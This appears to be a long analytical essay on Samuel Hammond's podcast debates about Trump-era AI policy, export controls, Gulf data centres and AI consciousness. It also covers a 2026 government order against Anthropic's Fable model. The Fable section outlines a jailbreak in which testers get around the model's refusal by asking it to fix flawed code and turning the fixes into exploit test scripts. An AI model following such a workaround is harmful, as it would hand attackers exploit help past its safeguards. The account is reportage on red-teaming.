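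Labenz admired Musk too, but he didn't trust Trump to choose well or to listen afterwards. In February 2020 Trump had compared the number of Covid deaths with deaths from flu, and so missed that infections were growing exponentially. Many of his former cabinet members now said he should never hold power again. Labenz said John F. Kennedy had overruled his military advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, and he could more easily imagine Trump making such a moment worse. He said he would sooner trust Xi Jinping than Trump to oversee a joint government-industry AI project, although he did not want to live in Xi's China.

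Hammond replied that Trump was "a bit of a pacifist" whose threats were bargaining tactics, and that AI policy would depend mostly on how he delegated it. That doesn't fully answer Labenz, because the president chooses the delegates and can overrule them.

The recruits did join the administration. Hammond had singled out Michael Kratsios, Trump's former chief technology officer, as someone whose ability the public never saw. Kratsios now directs the White House science office. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026) names Emil Michael and Scott Kupor as vice chairs of the administration's AI task force. Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But Arjun thought people who argued as Hammond did relied too heavily on the Republican Party's past habits and underestimated how much Trump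 himself would matter.

### Creative destruction in a nuclear state

Hammond said that in business a new company can replace one that fails to adapt, as Netflix replaced Blockbuster, but that nothing comparable happens to a public body such as the National Institutes of Health. He thought the United States was living off institutions it had built by the 1960s, and that some destruction would have to come before any rebuilding. He said this might even mean firing 70 per cent of the staff to make room for a smaller number who could work at the speed of a technology company.

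He insisted that this was normal elsewhere. His political idol growing up was Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister who, he said, had fired a third of the federal civil service. Chrétien's government actually planned in its 1995 budget to cut about 45,000 jobs, roughly 14 per cent.

Labenz agreed that much of the government needed reform but thought the stakes were too high for this kind. The United States has about 5,000 nuclear weapons, and a president can order their use without anyone else's approval. He compared Trump to a tornado. A town may end up with a nicer main street afterward, but nobody would choose to go through one. Hammond said that he was talking about reforming agencies and that state collapse would be catastrophic.

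The two proved hard to keep apart. During the mass dismissals of February 2025, the Energy Department laid off up to 350 people at the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal, then reversed almost all of the layoffs within days, the Associated Press reported. No accident followed, but the episode suggests that the officials in charge fired people without knowing what their jobs were.

The two also disagreed about small reforms. Trump had helped to kill a bipartisan border bill earlier in 2024, and Hammond defended the Republicans who opposed it. He argued that a partial fix relieves the pressure for deeper change and uses up the political will to achieve it. Labenz thought this approach would be dangerous for AI policy, because a government that waits for the ideal reform may run out of time. He preferred to take whatever gains were available, for example by abolishing the filibuster, which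 lets a Senate minority block most bills.

### Export controls and the race with China

Hammond and Labenz disagreed most sharply over export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. The Biden administration had introduced them in 2022 and tightened them in 2023. Hammond supported the controls but Labenz did not, which put Labenz at odds with both Harris and Trump.

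Hammond said he might have opposed the controls if he had thought AGI was far off, because they antagonised China and were easy to evade. But he expected AGI soon and thought an extra year or two of American lead could be decisive. Even if China stole an AGI from an American laboratory, he argued, it would still need enormous numbers of chips to put it to work across an economy. He also thought control of the hardware would let the United States set the rules for how others used AI, perhaps by building location checks or kill switches into the chips.

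He expected the controls to have more effect over time. They barred chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's H100, and by his figures Nvidia had made about half a million of those in 2023 and would make 4 million in 2024. China would miss out on more computing power as production grew.

Hammond's figures also support Labenz's earlier point that if chip sales are growing exponentially, most of them are still to come. The chips made in 2023 were only a ninth of the two-year total. America could have waited, kept the threat in reserve and cut China off later. But in the meantime, China could have stockpiled chips and bought the machines to make its own.

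Labenz's deeper worry was that the controls might lead China to develop a different kind of AI that nobody outside the country understood. Language models have a fair grasp of human values, and in 2024 American and Chinese researchers were still publishing papers together. If China lost access to American chips and then to American research, it might turn to something like a system trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns whatever behaviour earns it rewards. He reminded Hammond that the *Ninety-five theses on AI* had warned against dismissing such systems too early. He also thought that if anyone destroyed the world with AI, it would very probably be an American company.

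Hammond answered that any approach would need hardware, so the controls would slow an unfamiliar Chinese system as much as a familiar one. He admitted a longer-term risk that China might invent a new type of chip and overtake everyone. But he thought that was a long way off, because China's national chipmaker had been trying since 2000 and still seemed at least a decade behind.

They also disagreed about what a lead was for. Hammond imagined a productivity boom that would pay for better defences. Labenz thought China would see only an attempt to hold it down, and that a race for lasting military dominance would leave both countries living with a permanent threat, as they already do with nuclear weapons. He guessed that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war was at least 0.1 per cent a year, and perhaps 0.5 per cent or more. Over a century, those rates compound to about 10 and 39 per cent.

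### The predictions against the record

Hammond expected Trump to replace Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day but to keep its reporting rules for the largest models. GigaLaw's *Trump Revokes Biden's Executive Order on Reducing Risks from AI* explains that the order had required developers of risky systems to share safety test results with the government before release. For general-purpose models, the rules applied to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting requirement.

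Much of what remains is voluntary. Companies still agree to let a federal centre test their models before release, a practice that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration. Trump's June 2026 order tells agencies to identify powerful models by testing how well they can hack, instead of by the compute used to train them, and says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. In the September 2026 accord, six companies promised to work with independent auditors. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hammond was right that Trump's government would want to watch frontier models, but wrong that it would keep the legal duty to report. Harris would probably have kept Biden's order, but nobody can know whether it would have worked better for the models of 2026.

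His forecast of "Manhattan Projects" for AI came from a leaked draft order by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The nearest thing to one is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It applies AI to scientific research through the Energy Department and other agencies. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, reports that 24 technology companies attended its first official meeting. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts its size at $5 billion, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. The comparison is mostly rhetorical, because the original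 project concentrated people and money on one weapon, while Genesis spreads a modest sum over hundreds of scientific problems. Genesis also differs greatly from the alignment project that Hammond proposed in 2023.

He also promised "a much tighter ship", with fewer leaks and less internal conflict. Officials no longer seem to sabotage Trump as some reportedly did in his first term, when his economic adviser Gary Cohn was said to have taken trade documents off his desk. But they still fight over AI. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a planned rule on chip exports, which a former official told Freifeld (2026) probably reflected internal disagreement. In May, Trump pulled an earlier version of the June order after technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Leaks have also continued,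 with Axios learning about the negotiations from unnamed sources.

On immigration, Hammond wanted a points system like Canada's, which ranks applicants by education and skills. He said Republican leaders had "rolled" Trump in his first term by persuading him to cut taxes first, and that this would not happen again. Trump's main law of 2025 was another tax cut, though it included about $170 billion for immigration enforcement. Congress passed no points system that year. The administration did change the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, by weighting its lottery towards higher-paid jobs and charging $100,000 for many new applications. The weighting slightly resembles a points system, but the fee deters some of the people a points system is meant to attract. Hammond had argued in his essay that visible restrictions might have to come first to make a more generous system acceptable later,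 but so far only the restrictions have been introduced.

His confidence that China would stay well behind has held up better for chips than for models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best models that American companies offer to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights, as a group, were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the full gap is wider. Even so, it does not appear to include the one or two extra years that Hammond hoped for.

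China never lost access to American chips, so this is an imperfect test of export controls. Chinese companies rented the chips in data centres abroad, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100. This access may explain why Labenz's fear has not come true either. The leading Chinese models are language models much like the American ones, and anyone can download and study many of them.

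A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to rented chips entirely. That supports Hammond's belief that hardware is the constraint. Losing that access would also give Chinese developers their strongest reason yet to look for the separate path that Labenz was worried about.

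## The 2026 appearances: US strategy, the Gulf, AI consciousness and the Fable dispute

By February 2026 Hammond was less sure that the United States would gain most from building the best AI. In 2024 he had thought an extra year or two of lead time could be decisive. He told Labenz and Prakash Narayanan on The Cognitive Revolution's live show that AI might instead bring a "reversal of fortune" by making the things Americans sell to the world very cheap.

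Hammond started from the old economic puzzle of why water, which people need to live, costs almost nothing while diamonds are expensive. The answer is that water is plentiful and diamonds are scarce. For 40 years, he said, American companies had kept the design, software, finance and management, where the profits were, and let China and others do the manufacturing. If AI makes that kind of work as plentiful as water, profits should move to whatever stays scarce, such as factories. As a precedent, he cited the Emirates, which depended on exporting pearls until Japanese growers learned to farm them and the price collapsed.

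Narayanan objected that Americans also buy more knowledge work than anyone else, so they would gain as customers. Hammond agreed that consumers would do well, but he thought AI could shrink GDP by turning it into consumer surplus (the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay), which a country can't easily redirect to other uses.

Both points are true, but for different customers. Suppose a client pays an American law firm $1 million a year, and AI then does the work for $10,000. An American client could invest the $990,000 it saves in a factory at home, while a German client's savings would stay in Germany. Hammond's worry is therefore mostly about exports, as it was with the pearl divers. The United States sells more than $1 trillion of services abroad each year, though that includes tourism and transport. American AI companies could recover some of the lost income through fees, unless cheap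 Chinese models force those fees down.

Hammond expected China to copy American AI quickly and then get more out of it, because its manufacturers already have the practical know-how. He still doubted that China would soon make the best chips, but he thought older chips might be good enough if it had the electricity to run a great many of them. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when he had treated chips as almost all that mattered in the contest, although he still opposed selling advanced chips to China.

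### A B-plus, leaving out chips

Labenz asked Hammond how the Trump administration had done, apart from its decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China, and Hammond gave it "like a B-plus". He liked its AI Action Plan, its close contact with industry and its efforts to rebuild manufacturing. He also praised Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The episode's show notes mistakenly say he was assessing the Biden administration.

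He was comparing Trump with the president the country might otherwise have had, and he said the government was still doing far too little. The grade is narrow because it rests on a comparison nobody can check and leaves out the policy he had cared about most in 2024. He was also disappointed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive of 2025, which he said had pursued savings and "shiny issues" instead of modernising the government's systems. The government carried out the mass dismissals he had been ready to accept in 2024 but did not do most of the rebuilding.

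On energy, Labenz quoted Musk's warning that by the end of 2026 companies would have chips they couldn't switch on. Hammond credited the administration with opening federal land to oil and gas and with changing the official attitude to nuclear power. He thought its freeze on wind and solar had drawbacks, and he saw no clear security threat in buying Chinese solar panels. Much of the problem was outside federal control. State regulators, utilities and local opponents can all delay a power line, and the few companies that make gas turbines won't expand without firm orders.

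Hammond expected most of these bets to succeed in five to ten years, and the first small modular reactor to start up around the end of the decade. That date is awkward because he expects human-level AI before then. He conceded that American politics might "end up being our downfall".

### What the United States gets from the Gulf

This is why he favoured building abroad. In Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the largest such project, a campus that should eventually draw five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are to operate its data centres. OpenAI and its partners are taking one gigawatt for their Stargate UAE project. The White House announced that in return the UAE would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and would tighten its rules against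 passing on American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

Labenz saw "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the usual defence of such deals, because officials talk of spreading American values through American technology and then make the deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. He asked whether the real attraction was that these countries could issue permits quickly. Hammond largely agreed, and added that they have enormous oil and gas reserves as well as sunshine. He had visited Dubai's electricity and water authority, which runs data centres alongside its power stations and had, by his figures, 19 gigawatts of capacity. (He seems to have confused two projects, because the record-holding solar-powered data centre he described is in Dubai and the five-gigawatt campus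 is in Abu Dhabi.) Narayanan, who used to work in energy, pointed out that gas is expensive to ship and that a data centre lets a country export its energy as computation.

Five gigawatts of continuous power comes to about 44 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 1 per cent of US electricity consumption. The United States has that much electricity, but the Emirates can offer it in one place and soon.

The strongest objection follows from Hammond's own 2024 argument that a stolen AGI is of little use without the chips to run it. If he is right, a government with five gigawatts of chips on its soil has a lot of leverage, whoever manages the buildings. The chips are also within range of Iranian missiles and drones, which matters more since the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. The promised investment in American data centres offsets some of these risks, but only if the Emirates delivers it.

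### Surveillance with an audit trail

Labenz also worried about domestic surveillance. He mentioned the data company Palantir's closeness to the administration, and said its co-founders were funding a campaign against a New York assemblyman over a bill on transparency for AI developers. Hammond did not address the campaign. He said he had never opposed surveillance as such, and repeated his 2023 worry that private bodies would take it over if the government failed to act. He also feared that the government might install surveillance tools without protecting civil liberties.

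Hammond's answer was technology that limits what each analyst can see and records every search. He said Palantir's founders had set out to build this after watching counterterrorism erode people's rights, and he thought their commitment was "quite real". Labenz replied that he knew of no website where he could look up who had been watching him, although Estonians have one. Hammond said he had hoped DOGE would build something similar, but Americans distrust any national identity system. He did not suggest who outside the agency would read the search logs and punish abuse, and the logs protect people only if someone does.

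He made the same case for exports. He argued that governments everywhere will buy tools of social control as AI unsettles them, and that it would be better for them to buy American tools with safeguards than Chinese ones without. But the buyer decides how to use the tools, even when the seller is in a democracy. In 2016 the research group Citizen Lab traced an attempt to hack the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati dissident, to software from the Israeli firm NSO Group, and suspected the Emirati government was behind it.

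### Whether language models have an inner life

Narayanan then read out a post in which Hammond put the likelihood that language models have "some kind of inner life" at more than 50 per cent. In his introduction, Labenz describes this as a belief that current AIs are at least as likely to be conscious as not. Hammond's phrase is looser and could cover something much less vivid than human experience.

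He bases the estimate on what he calls Kantian evolutionary naturalism. On this hypothesis, general intelligence, language, culture and social rules are a single package, as they seem to have appeared together in human evolution. Early humans lived in groups that held members to what they said and did. Someone who can be held to a claim has to treat it as their own and make it consistent with everything else they have said. Immanuel Kant called the result the unity of apperception, meaning that a person's experiences all belong to one subject. Hammond said that when he looks at his screen, the image is there *for him*. He takes the terms commitments, entitlements and keeping score from the philosopher Robert Brandom.

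Hammond thinks something similar may happen to a language model in two stages. Learning to predict text could give it rich internal representations, but these would be fragments that don't belong to any single self. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for finishing longer tasks on its own. To succeed, it has to keep track of what it is doing and stay consistent, which may unify the fragments into something like a self. He suggested that Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains the Claude models to judge their own answers against written principles, might explain why Claude seems more aware of its situation and more willing to discuss its well-being.

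Claude's behaviour is weak evidence for this, because a model could learn to talk about its well-being if people reward it for doing so, much like the guilty-looking dogs in Hammond's 2023 comparison. The theory also has trouble with newborn babies and dogs, which have no language. If experience requires language and rules, they feel no pain, which few people believe. If they do feel pain, the theory explains how a creature comes to reason as a single agent, but not whether it feels anything.

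Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes the opposite view. In an August 2025 essay, *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, he argued that developers can already combine fluent language, memory, personality and goals into a system that convincingly claims to have experiences. He saw no evidence that such a system is conscious. He later told CNBC that people have rights because they can suffer, and that models have nothing like the body's pain system. He fears campaigns for AI rights and wants companies to stop building products that seem conscious.

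Suleyman's argument leaves little value in models' reports about themselves as evidence, but it doesn't refute Hammond, whose claim is about how a model is organised internally. Testing Hammond's claim would require measuring whether reinforcement learning makes a model's representations more unified, and he cited no such measurements. Both the estimate of "more than 50 per cent" and a flat denial therefore look too confident.

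Hammond drew few political conclusions and proposed neither rights for models nor limits on how people treat them. When Labenz asked how Republicans reacted to these ideas, Hammond said he hadn't discussed them with his conservative colleagues. He found it odd that the conservatives most worried about AI, often devout Catholics, were also the most certain that it could never be conscious. He thought the idea of AI consciousness was outside acceptable opinion on the left too, where many people still dismiss language models as parrots.

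### The order against Fable

Hammond's next appearance followed a test of how the government would handle a powerful model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners to use in defending software against hackers. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

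Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon with no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

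The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to an outside security researcher's account, which Narayanan read on air, the testers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable to review its security. When Fable refused, they asked it to fix the code, then turned its fixes into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code that exploited a flaw. But Anthropic found that weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

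Officials described a more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed the workaround opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. They also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said the White House had demanded Fable's withdrawal within 90 minutes without giving details.

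The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to provide staff to help test them.

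### Hammond's reading

Hammond spoke four days after the order, while the models were still off. The highlights episode includes only a small part of his segment, which lasted roughly 35 minutes according to the chapter times that Narayanan and Labenz published. He said he had first seen the order purely as punishment, part of the administration's fight with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. As details came out, he came to see the order as a miscommunication. As he understood it, people at Amazon had failed to reach Amodei and called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

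He also predicted that people would look back on the episode as the first use of Trump's June executive order, with its voluntary 30-day review. Fox Business' sources support this, saying officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case. But the review isn't really voluntary if the Commerce Department can shut down a model whose developer displeases reviewers.

Hammond's main complaint was that officials with little background in AI had made the decisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, employs engineers who study jailbreaks. Citing The Wall Street Journal, he told The Cognitive Revolution's hosts that CAISI was on "total lockdown". Its staff could not take meetings or publish research, including finished evaluations of Chinese models. The outcome of the dispute supports his complaint. CAISI's researchers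 tested Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If someone had asked them on 12 June, the government might have needed only a few days of testing and no export controls.

Hammond was too pessimistic about how the dispute could be resolved. He thought that if officials demanded an end to jailbreaks, Anthropic could never comply, because nobody knows how to prevent them all. Officials instead accepted a fix for one jailbreak and a promise of closer cooperation.

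He also wanted the government to treat rival companies alike, since "even bad law should be fairly applied". The government also acted against OpenAI, but more gently. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Hammond advised Anthropic not to ignore politics. He said the administration runs on relationships and that someone at the company should be in a group chat with the main officials, as he was sure OpenAI's leaders were. That is probably good advice, but under such a government a company's treatment depends on whom it knows, which is the opposite of the impersonal rules he had defended in 2023.

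### What the other guests thought

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the evidence was close to worthless, but he saw a possible danger. An attacker could ask Fable to fix a program, then compare the two versions to find the original's weaknesses. Mythos had already found flaws in real software that weaker models had missed, so the government could easily have tested this by giving Fable the unrepaired code and seeing whether it fixed them. Even so, he thought Amodei should have taken the model down for a weekend as an expensive signal of good faith, especially since officials had threatened export controls weeks before.

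Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the AI consultancy AE Studio, put more of the blame on AI safety researchers. His firm had surveyed hundreds of them and found that fewer than 2 per cent were right of centre. He thought this made it hard for them to judge a Republican administration fairly, and that they should have welcomed a government willing to act. Labenz admitted he might be guilty of this, though the transcript attributes the line to Hammond. The survey is a good reason for researchers to distrust their first reactions, but it has no bearing on whether Fable was dangerous.

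Hammond had assumed that the Commerce Department's powers over software were broad enough, but Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, doubted it. The department can control software and technical information that leaves the country, but its guidance did not count cloud services as exports, and Fable's users never receive the model itself. The House had passed a bill to close that gap, but it was not yet law. Bloomfield also saw a First Amendment problem if officials were punishing Anthropic for its views, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* that a government may not use otherwise lawful powers that way. Anthropic complied, so the dispute ended without settling the question.

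Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI catastrophe, was delighted by the order. He called it a "clown show" with bad motives, but took it as proof that a government can halt an AI company. It is a limited precedent for the pause he wants, because it restricted who could use a finished model and did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training the next one.

The order also weakened the foreign policy that Hammond had praised in February. Washington had now shown it could cut foreigners off from a leading American model, as noted in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary. Any country deciding whether to build on American AI has to account for that risk, which makes Chinese models it can download and keep look safer.

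Hammond was not surprised that the government had stepped in. He called superintelligence "a direct challenge to the sovereign", and thought no state would leave something a hundred times the size of the Manhattan Project in private hands for long. In 2023 he had half-jokingly said that challenge would come after 2040, a joke he has since dropped. In November 2026 he renamed his think tank's AI programme and, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, called superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness".
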